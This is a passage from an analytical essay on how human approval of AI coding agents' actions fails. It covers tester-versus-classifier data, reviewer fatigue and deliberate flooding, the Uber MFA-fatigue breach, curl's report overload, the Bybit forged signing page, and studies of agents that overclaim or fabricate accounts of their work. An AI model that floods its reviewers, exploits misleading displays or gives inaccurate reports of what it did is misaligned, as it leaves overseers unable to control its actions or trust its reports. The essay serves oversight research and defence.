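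Testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
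|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their judgement had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 of those 116. The commands that got past the classifier probably looked less dangerous to people as well.

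Anthropic also reports that testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may well explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment never measured the same person twice. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised the dangerous command's position in the session. If the command appeared at a set time instead of at a prompt number chosen in advance, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include disproportionately many fast clickers. That group would reject less often even if nobody's attention had declined.

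The decline accounts for few of the misses, because the testers' rate was already low near the start. If they had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, reducing the 910 misses by only 36. Rarity alone doesn't obviously explain the misses either, since the alert reviewer in the earlier calculation still caught about half of the harmful requests at a prevalence of 1%. The testers may have been unable to recognise the danger, may not have looked, or may have thought that nothing was at stake.

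That last possibility is the best reason to doubt that 13.6% applies to developers at work, because a tester in someone else's test environment has no code to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 82.2% of those who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Nearly a third said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

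Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product just as it was making that product the default. It used clearly dangerous commands, which are the easy case for a classifier built to block them. An earlier version of the classifier had missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at the company. Anthropic said at the time that switching to auto mode was arguably a regression for someone who reviews every action carefully.

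The experiment also lacks a false-alarm rate for either side. A classifier could block 89% of dangerous commands by blocking nearly everything, but that seems unlikely here because the earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

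The result still has some value despite these limitations. Developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier on these commands, and I know of no study in which reviewers came close.

### What outside studies add

No outside group has repeated the experiment with developers working on their own code. The closest study is a preregistered experiment with people who don't work in software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for.

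The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and let 94.1% of the required actions through. Counting blocked overreach as hits and blocked required actions as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. If Anthropic's testers rejected about 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts in general, their d′ was roughly 0.8 and their c 1.5. On that assumption, Yan's participants were both better at spotting bad requests and more willing to refuse.

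The task made this easier because every prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the requests were overreach, so participants had frequent reasons to say no. Some of Yan's labels are also debatable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan labeled overreach but many people would regard as helpful. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

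A second group of 44 participants saw only the actions that a language model had escalated. The model escalated all seven overreach actions, but the participants still approved them 46% of the time.

A third group of 35 first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything one by one. Part of that gap may exist because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests. But 60% of all the overreach in this group went through, so selection can't explain the whole gap. The assignment also wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited some participants for this group alone. Perhaps people who choose "ask" feel, once they are asked, that the safeguard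 has already worked.

The outside evidence on developers' habits is mostly self-reported. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. People probably overstate their care in such surveys, so the true share of careful readers may well be lower.

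Three quarters of the same people said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they looked harder at anything unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided they can tell from the prompt which requests are risky. It would not help someone who sees `python3 setup.py` in a project where they expect it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

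Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without a close look. The figure for the rest was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers seem to regard the code as the thing to check, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. A survey taken at one time can't show that awareness makes people careless, but the result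 does suggest that a warning email to staff wouldn't accomplish much.

Self-reports are also limited because people may not notice when they stop checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified faulty work when something visibly failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. They were judging finished code, not permission requests, but a harmful command awaiting approval resembles a silent defect because nothing has failed yet when the reviewer has to decide.

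### Reports of damaged files

Experiments and surveys do not establish whether poor review leads to actual losses. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. Most came from GitHub issue trackers, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database.

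Problems with user review were a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. Six reports involved both. Reports could have several causes, and shortcomings in the software around the model were more common, contributing to 218.

These counts don't measure how often review fails. People post about disasters such as a deleted home directory, not about prompts they sensibly rejected, and nobody knows how many millions of approvals went well. An agent did much of the labelling under the supervision of the researchers, who were also building a filesystem designed to solve the problems they describe.

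In most of the 105 reports, nobody was reviewing the agent's actions when the damage occurred, because the user had already turned the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues blame the number of prompts, since users who left them on had to answer hundreds in a session. Their scheme has no category for a user who saw a clear prompt and approved it without reading, which is what most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done. Such cases may be missing partly because few people would admit that in a public complaint.

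The 31 failures involving uninformative prompts are of a different kind, and more attention wouldn't have prevented many of them. Suppose a programmer's agent asks to run `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building a project, and one of the project's dependencies is malicious. The build can read the programmer's private login key and change their shell settings. The prompt shows only the build command, which is what the programmer expects to see.

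## Flooding a reviewer with requests

The users who turned off their agents' prompts did so because there were too many, though nobody was trying to wear them down. The number of requests becomes a security problem when someone else can raise it, because whoever controls a reviewer's workload partly controls how carefully the reviewer reads.

Flooding a reviewer most closely resembles a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a computer so much traffic that it can't serve anyone else. Flooding exhausts the reviewer's attention. In both cases, a request takes much less effort to send than to handle. An overloaded server usually stops answering, which people soon notice. An overloaded reviewer might also stop answering, which engineers call failing closed, and then harmless work waits along with everything else. Or the reviewer might keep answering without reading, which engineers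 call failing open, and then harmful requests go through while the approval gate seems to be working normally.

Flooding can help an attacker in two ways. A large number of harmless requests can hide a harmful one, or the attacker can repeat a harmful request until the reviewer approves it. Repetition works even on a reviewer who never tires. If the chance of a mistaken approval is p each time, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken approval in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is about 10% after 10 requests, 40% after 50 and 63% after 100. Real answers aren't independent. Fatigue should raise p as the requests continue, while suspicion should lower it.

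### Repeated login requests at Uber

Many companies protect accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires something besides a password. In one common form, the account holder approves a login by tapping a request on their phone. The account holder is then a reviewer, and a harmful request is a login attempt by someone else.

Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes how an attacker got into a contractor's account in September 2022. The attacker had the contractor's password, which Uber thinks the attacker probably bought after malware infected the contractor's own device. The attacker tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login. The contractor didn't approve the first requests, but eventually accepted one.

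From that account the attacker reached several other employees' accounts, which gave access to tools including G-Suite and Slack. The attacker posted a message to the whole company, made some internal sites display a graphic image, and downloaded Slack messages and, apparently, data from a tool for managing invoices. Uber took some internal tools offline and froze changes to its code. Its investigation was still under way, but it had found no sign that the attacker reached the systems behind its apps, customers' accounts, or the databases of card numbers and trip histories.

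This attack is called MFA fatigue, or push bombing, and has its own entry in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Uber doesn't say whether fatigue was why the contractor accepted. They might have wanted the requests to stop, assumed the software was faulty, or tapped the wrong button. The rarity of harmful requests is unlikely to be the reason, because every request the contractor hadn't started was harmful.

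According to press reports relayed by HALOCK, a security consultancy, the attacker said he had texted an employee while posing as corporate IT and persuaded them to reveal a password. This conflicts with Uber's account of where the password came from, and it doesn't explain the contractor's approval. If he did contact the contractor, though, the breach was partly social engineering, and a run of unexplained requests could have made a message from "IT" more believable. The approval followed repeated requests, but it is unclear from this case how much fatigue contributed.

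### Why number matching helps

An ordinary login prompt looks much the same whether the account holder or an attacker is logging in, and one tap approves it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded to attacks that flood account holders with these prompts by publishing *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022). With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the account holder must type into the phone app to approve the request.

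Someone logging in can read the number off their own screen. When an attacker is logging in, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the account holder has nothing to copy. A tired or irritated person could approve the old prompt by reflex. Number matching makes them verify that the login is theirs, and they don't have to be more alert than before because a careless tap no longer approves anything. In the formula above, p falls to roughly the chance of guessing the number, unless somebody gives it to the account holder.

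CISA rates number matching as resistant to push bombing but vulnerable to phishing, in which an attacker deceives the account holder into helping. In its announcement, CISA (2022) recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt login methods that resist phishing. The way number matching works is a good reason to expect a large reduction in mistaken approvals, but CISA's ratings are verbal and don't estimate the size of that reduction.

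Number matching would protect a coding agent's approval gate less than it protects logins. A login request should be approved only if the account holder started the login, and seeing the number is good evidence that they did. A programmer reviewing an agent's command did start the session, but they need to judge whether the command is safe, and a number wouldn't help with that. They could copy the number as thoughtlessly as they now press "yes".

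### Bug reports that overwhelmed curl

A flood of requests can overwhelm reviewers even when nobody intends an attack. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have documented this in unusual detail. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to them, and a security team of seven decides whether it is real. If the team is overloaded, the main danger is that a report of a real flaw waits behind false reports, not that someone approves a harmful action. So this isn't reviewer manipulation, but it strains reviewers' attention in much the same way.

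From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports used to describe genuine vulnerabilities. He says the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted AI-written reports, many of them about flaws that didn't exist. He had complained in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that these reports were exhausting the team. About 20% of that year's submissions up to July were obvious "AI slop", and the team suspected AI in many of the others.

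Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. The eight that arrived in the week before he wrote would therefore have taken 12 to 96 hours of work. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of it. Even if each report took three people only half an hour each, the team would have spent about 10 hours per genuine vulnerability when 15% of reports were genuine, and 30 hours when 5% were.

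Stenberg thought many of the reporters were sincerely trying to help. He later suspected more of them of bad faith because they exaggerated their findings and rarely offered a fix, but even they seem to have wanted a reward or recognition, not to exhaust the security team.

Stenberg had compared the problem to denial of service before it reached its worst. The team could dismiss a really bad report in minutes, but a long, plausible one took far more work to disprove, and enough of those could force the team to stop everything else. The burden therefore depends on both the number of requests and how convincing they are, and AI tools made convincing reports much easier to write.

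Attempts to discourage bad reports mostly failed. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, Stenberg added a form that required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

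### When the reports got better

The bad reports then nearly disappeared, but the total number of submissions rose. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, and more of the rest described real bugs that weren't security problems. AI tools were improving over the same months, so it is hard to know how much ending the rewards contributed.

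By late May the team was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. He rejects the common advice to ignore AI-written reports, because many now describe real flaws and ignoring those would leave curl's users exposed. Better reports don't necessarily take less time to check. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes these reports as easy to generate and hard to process, with each issue taking hours to days of work. By this stage curl's problem was closer to an overload of legitimate requests than to an attack.

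The team eventually chose to fail closed. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the team would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to code they had neglected. No emergency arose. He couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited from the pause, but he doubted it.

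The harm such a pause does depends on what arrives during it. In the autumn, one report revealed a rather significant flaw, and the team brought its next release forward to 14 October. Stenberg says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would also fix 21 less serious ones. If that report had come in early July from someone without a support contract, it would have waited about a month.

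Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). He blamed duplicate reports from people who run the same tools and find the same bugs. Even when a duplicate is accurate, someone has to read it to find out that it adds nothing. A Linux Foundation survey found that the problem was worst on large projects, whose maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026).

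GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now requires anyone who reports a flaw in its own products to include a working demonstration. This moves some of the work of checking back to the sender. It may also help keep good reporters. The security researcher Shubham Shah said slow reviews were driving him away from programmes he had contributed to for a decade. If people like him leave, genuine reports become a smaller share of the queue, and reviewers have even less reason to expect one.

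### Giving the reviewer a limited capacity

Curl's experience shows that attention runs out, but not how many requests a guard can send a reviewer before further requests do harm. Researchers working on "learning to defer" have tried to answer a similar question. They build systems that decide whether a machine or a human expert should judge each case. Early methods assumed that the expert was equally good all day and could take any number of cases.

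Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, dropped the second assumption. They point out that without a limit on each expert's workload, a system might send every case to its best expert. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit. It cut that cost by 8.4% on average in tests on financial fraud alerts. However, the nine fraud analysts in each team were simulated, and their accuracy didn't fall as they took on more cases.

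*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduced FALCON, a system that accounts for the expert's fatigue. It counts the cases it has already sent to the expert and uses that count when deciding whether to send the next one. In its model, the expert's accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first twentieth of the session, then declines towards 70%. FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, but again the experts were simulated. Because the simulation used the kind of fatigue that FALCON was built for, the result provides little evidence about whether real experts tire in this way.

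Turan applied both ideas to coding agents, and credits FALCON for the tiring reviewer and DeCCaF for the treatment of costs and capacity. In Turan's model, the probability that a reviewer catches a harmful action is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C the reviewer catches everything. After that, reliability falls by a fixed amount with each request until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan uses a slope of 0.02 and a floor of 0.2. With C = 25, the formula gives these values:

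| Requests in the session | Reliability on the last request | Average reliability over the session |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 65 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 125 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The first and last rows correspond to Turan's two guards, with five and five hundred escalations a day. A harmful action at a random place in the queue is certain to be caught in the first case and has a 27% chance of being caught in the second.

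Turan then ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that a language model and a set of rules had scored for risk. The guard escalates every action above a threshold risk score to the reviewer and allows the rest. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful actions bypass the reviewer, but it sends more requests to a reviewer who is past capacity.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
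|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the guard does best when it escalates 80 of the 125 actions (64%). Escalating all 125 would raise the share of harmful actions that get through from 42% to 57%. When the model left out fatigue and used Turan's penalty of 50 for a missed catastrophe, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything.

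Extra requests can do harm because they make the reviewer less reliable on later ones. Suppose a session already runs well past 65 requests, and the guard adds one more near the start. The reviewer gives the new request full attention, but every later request moves back one place. The reviewer's reliability drops by 0.02 on each of forty later requests, for a total loss of 0.8. The extra request is therefore worth sending only if it is at least 80% as likely to be harmful as the requests it pushes back.

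Escalating less therefore helps only if the guard can roughly distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. If it rated every action as equally risky, each additional request would still slightly increase the total number of harmful actions caught, and the best policy would be to escalate everything, even to an exhausted reviewer. Limited reviewer capacity justifies dropping the least risky requests, but not dropping requests at random.

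### How much to trust the model

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and tested no people. If reviewers become less reliable as their workload grows and the guard can rank actions reasonably well, some middle rate of escalation is likely to come out best, so the result follows more from the assumptions than from anything learned about reviewers. Turan says much the same and proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers as the next step.

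The 125 actions are also unlike ordinary work. Turan weighted the set towards hard cases and was the only person to label it. The labels count 83 actions, about two thirds, as dangerous. Of these, 52 are labelled only "needs approval", which covers actions a sensible reviewer might well allow. Where harmful requests are rare, the best share to escalate could be much lower than 64%.

The order of the actions also seems to matter. If the 83 dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the formula implies that just over half would get through under full escalation with C = 25. Turan reports 57%, which suggests that the dangerous actions came somewhat late in the queue, when the simulated reviewer was already tired.

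Turan also simulated deliberate flooding, with one malicious action in a stream of routine ones. After 50 routine actions, a guard that escalated 88% of them had sent its reviewer about 44 requests, and the reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time. A guard that escalated 26% had sent only 13, and its reviewer caught the malicious action every time. But after about 250 routine actions, the second reviewer had also reached the floor and approved the malicious action 80% of the time. Selective escalation raises the traffic an attacker needs, here by a factor of about 3.4 (88 divided by 26), but an attacker who can generate unlimited traffic will still be able to send enough to wear the reviewer down.

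Even that advantage holds only if the more selective guard always escalates the malicious action, as a success rate of zero for the attacker implies. A guard that lets more actions run unreviewed has more chances to let the malicious one through, and then the reviewer's freshness makes no difference. The rates of 88% and 26% come from only 42 safe actions, 12 of which Turan chose because they look dangerous, so both guards would probably interrupt less often in normal use.

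Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, before their rejection rate declined, so the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything may be the least realistic one. Reviewers like them would still approve most harmful requests even if they were not flooded.

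## When the reviewer is shown something other than what will happen

A tired reviewer can miss a warning sign that is on the screen, but false context removes the sign, so even a rested reviewer can't see it. When harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones, d′, the measure of how well a reviewer can tell them apart, is 0. The reviewer can then stop half of the harmful requests only by rejecting half of the harmless ones too.

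### From the action to the reviewer's understanding

A person or program describes an action, a screen displays the description, and the reviewer works out from the display what will happen. At each stage, information can be missing, misleading or forged.

A screen can mislead a reviewer by leaving out the fact that matters, even if everything it shows is true. For example, a clerk who has to release a payment to a supplier might see the right payee and amount, but not that someone changed the supplier's bank details the day before.

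Misleading information comes from its apparent source but leads the reviewer to a wrong conclusion. If the clerk reads in the request that the payment is a deposit, they may wrongly assume that the company can get the money back.

Forging information means replacing its content or disguising its origin. For example, a clerk reads the supplier's account number on the screen while the bank receives a different one.

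A careful clerk could approve all three payments. Someone who knows that fraudsters often change bank details might ask about them, and someone who wonders about the word "deposit" might look up the contract. But the clerk can't tell from the screen, however closely they read it, that the bank is about to receive a different account number. They would need another source to discover that, such as a phone call to the supplier.

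### What Bybit's signers approved

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. It stored a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold" wallet, and moved some to a "hot" wallet when it needed funds at hand. The cold wallet was a program on the Ethereum network, supplied by the company Safe. According to Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack*, the wallet carried out an instruction only if three of six authorised people had signed it.

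On 21 February 2025, three signers approved what they believed was a routine transfer from Bybit's cold wallet to its hot wallet. Bybit (2025) announced the same day that an attack had "masked the signing interface". Ben Zhou, the chief executive, signed last. Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Says $1.4B ETH Hack May Stem From Safe Wallet Compromise* summarises a livestream in which he said he had checked the web address and the destination of the transfer. The site was Safe's official one, and the page showed one of Bybit's own wallets as the destination.

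The three had in fact signed an instruction to replace the program that controlled the cold wallet, which gave the attackers everything inside. The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that Bybit's chief financial officer phoned Zhou half an hour later to tell him that all the ether was gone.

Bybit put the loss at more than $1.5 billion, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives about the same figure. The amounts that Benzinga lists for each currency add up to $1.44 billion, including $1.12 billion for 401,347 ether. The totals probably differ because people valued the coins at different prices.

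Safe's team traced the attack to a developer's compromised computer (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). The attackers had used it to alter the web page where Safe's customers review and sign transactions. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, found that the altered page worked normally except when one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the cold wallet. It then displayed the expected transfer while the signer's device received a different instruction. Rivas and colleagues had to infer from the attackers' code what the later signers saw. Their inference agrees with Zhou's statement, quoted in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*, that all the signers saw the correct address.

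Safe's team added that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in its source code. Bybit (2025) said that outside experts it had hired had found no sign of a compromise in its systems. Each company had an interest in clearing itself, but both statements can be true, because the theft required only a false web page and people who relied on it.

### The display that the attackers didn't control

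Zhou had a second source of information in the Ledger he signed with. A Ledger is a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen that keeps the signing key off the computer. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* notes that the malicious instruction went to the Ledger while the web page showed a legitimate one. Zhou later admitted that he "didn't check fully" what the device displayed.

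It is hard to say how much a full check would have helped. Rivas and colleagues set the intended and malicious instructions side by side, as a common wallet program would show them. Both consist mostly of long strings of letters and digits. The destination differed, and so did the operation type field, which had changed from 0 to 1. The 1 meant that the wallet would run somebody else's code with the wallet's own authority.

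Rivas and colleagues think that reviewing that field could have prevented the theft. But a legitimate Bybit transaction on 14 January had the same value there, so even a signer who understood the field might have accepted it. The changed destination was a better clue, if the device displayed it. Some hardware wallets can't show the contents of such a message and ask the user to approve it unseen.

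After Safe's statement, Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, asked whether the signers had signed blind or had failed to verify properly, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers signed blind and trusted the page, but don't establish which devices all three used. In either case, the signers faced two kinds of false context. The web page was forged, and the device's display was accurate but left out or obscured what they needed to know.

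### "What you see is what you sign"

A digital signature proves that a particular key signed particular data, but not what the key's owner saw. Security engineers therefore also aim for a property called "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the data a person approves are the data they saw.

For this to hold, the display has to take its content from the exact data that the person will sign. It must also be out of the attacker's reach, because whoever controls a screen can make it show anything, including a message that the details match. A confirmation box on the false Safe page would have repeated the false transfer. Finally, the person has to understand the display, or they will see what they sign without knowing what it does. Safe's altered page was easy to understand but failed the first two requirements, while Zhou's Ledger met them but was hard to understand.

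*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes this last problem as a mismatch between cryptographic data and the user's understanding. Wallets show content that is technically valid but reveals little about the purpose or consequence of signing it. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) lists three checks with which a user can, in principle, make up for this. The user verifies the transaction data on their main computer, confirms that the computer and the hardware wallet show the same fingerprint of those data, and then decodes the data again on a separate computer. The checks take several minutes per transaction, and few people, if any, do them routinely.

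Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, recommends a standard called EIP-7730 that lets a hardware wallet translate a transaction into ordinary language. The user would read, for example, that they are about to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 units of a dollar-linked currency, and would see when the offer expires, instead of a row of large numbers. The description appears on the isolated device, so malware on the computer can't change the transaction without also changing the description.

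The translation comes from a file that each application's developers write to tell the device how to describe its transactions. In 2025, staff at Ledger reviewed these files before adding them to a shared registry. A false description that got through the review would appear on a trustworthy screen. This system is still a large improvement, because a public file that rarely changes is easier to check than a web page that can change for one customer at one moment.

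A coding agent's approval prompt usually appears on the same computer that the agent is working on, so the programmer can rely on the prompt only if neither the agent nor anything it runs can alter the software that displays it.

### An accurate prompt that hides the effect

Even a perfectly secure display may not show the reviewer what will happen. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the prompt shows the exact command. But that command runs whatever is listed under "test" in the project's settings file, which may start other programs, and those may load code written by people the programmer has never heard of. The prompt looks the same whether the command runs harmless tests or deletes a folder.

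The programmer lacks information that they could get by opening the settings file, then the files it refers to, and so on. For a large project, that could take longer than fixing the bug by hand. Expertise helps less than one might expect, because an expert also sees only the two words and knows they are nearly always harmless.

Of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues studied of agents misusing their access to files, 31 involved uninformative prompts. They explain that the text of a command is a poor guide to what it will do, because different commands can have the same effect and one program can have different effects depending on its settings and environment. Trail of Bits gives an example from Ethereum, where the same transfer instruction moves the full amount of one currency but incurs a fee on another. A device could describe the instruction correctly and still leave the user wrong about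 the result.

A command's effect can also change after the reviewer approves it. A standing rule that allows `npm test` matches only the text of the command, so it will still apply next week even if the test script in `package.json` has changed.

### When an agent describes its own work

A reviewer who can't tell from a command what it will do may rely on the agent's explanation instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. After the work is done, the agent's summary is often the only account anyone reads, so a person may decide whether to approve the next step based on the agent's own description of what it did.

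*MCAIR* (2026) defines the most damaging kind of false testimony as a final report in which an agent claims or strongly implies that it completed the task as required, when the record of its actions doesn't support that conclusion. A shortcut that the agent openly discloses doesn't count.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took a random sample from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, and compared 435 work reports with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. The share in the whole collection is probably between 33% and 42%. A report can contain many claims, so the share of claims with this problem is probably lower.

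Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that a user challenged and for which the agent then admitted the problem. In one case, the user's program couldn't find certain database tables. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command it was supposed to run. Overall, 69% of the claims overstated how well the task had gone, and users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out each problem. The sample includes only problems that users caught, so claims that nobody checked may look different.

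Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues found an even higher rate in a controlled test, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They gave twelve models five tasks that required reading a set of files, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model could process all the files at once, and the instructions asked the agent to report how much it had reviewed. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

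| Outcome | Runs | Share of 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read something from every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent missed files and disclosed it | 152 | 13% |
| Agent missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

The agent missed at least one file in 774 runs, and its report was misleading in 622 of those (80%). The way reports misled varied by model. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in another 54 it made no such claim and didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 had no omissions of that second kind, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs.

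The figures also show that a reviewer can learn little from such a report. Agents had read something from every file in 32% of runs. Excluding the 152 runs with a disclosure leaves 988, of which at most 366 were complete, so a report with no disclosed gap raises the chance of a complete review to 37% at most. The claim of a complete review was therefore very weak evidence, and believing it could be risky. Agents that made it falsely missed defects planted by the researchers about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

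Agents may be more likely to cut file reviews short than other tasks, and a model judged what each report claimed. But the comparison with the files actually opened didn't depend on a model, and the one-line rule was lenient toward the agents.

User complaints show the same behaviour but do not establish how often it occurs. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the user reports described an agent misrepresenting its actions. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to harm it had done, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2025, in which Chowdhury and others found agents claiming actions they had never taken.

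False context does not require an intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues did not pressure the agents to conceal anything, and one explanation they mention is that training rewards work that appears successful. If an agent skips a third of the files and reports that it checked them all, it gives the reviewer false context even if nobody planned it.

### Why three approvals can be worth one

Organisations often require several approvals for risky actions, expecting one reviewer to catch what another misses. If each of three reviewers misses 10% of harmful requests, and their errors are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

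The errors stop being independent when all three reviewers rely on the same display. Suppose the display is false for a share s of harmful requests and convincing enough to deceive everyone who sees it. If each of n reviewers otherwise misses a share m, the share of harmful requests that all of them approve is

s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

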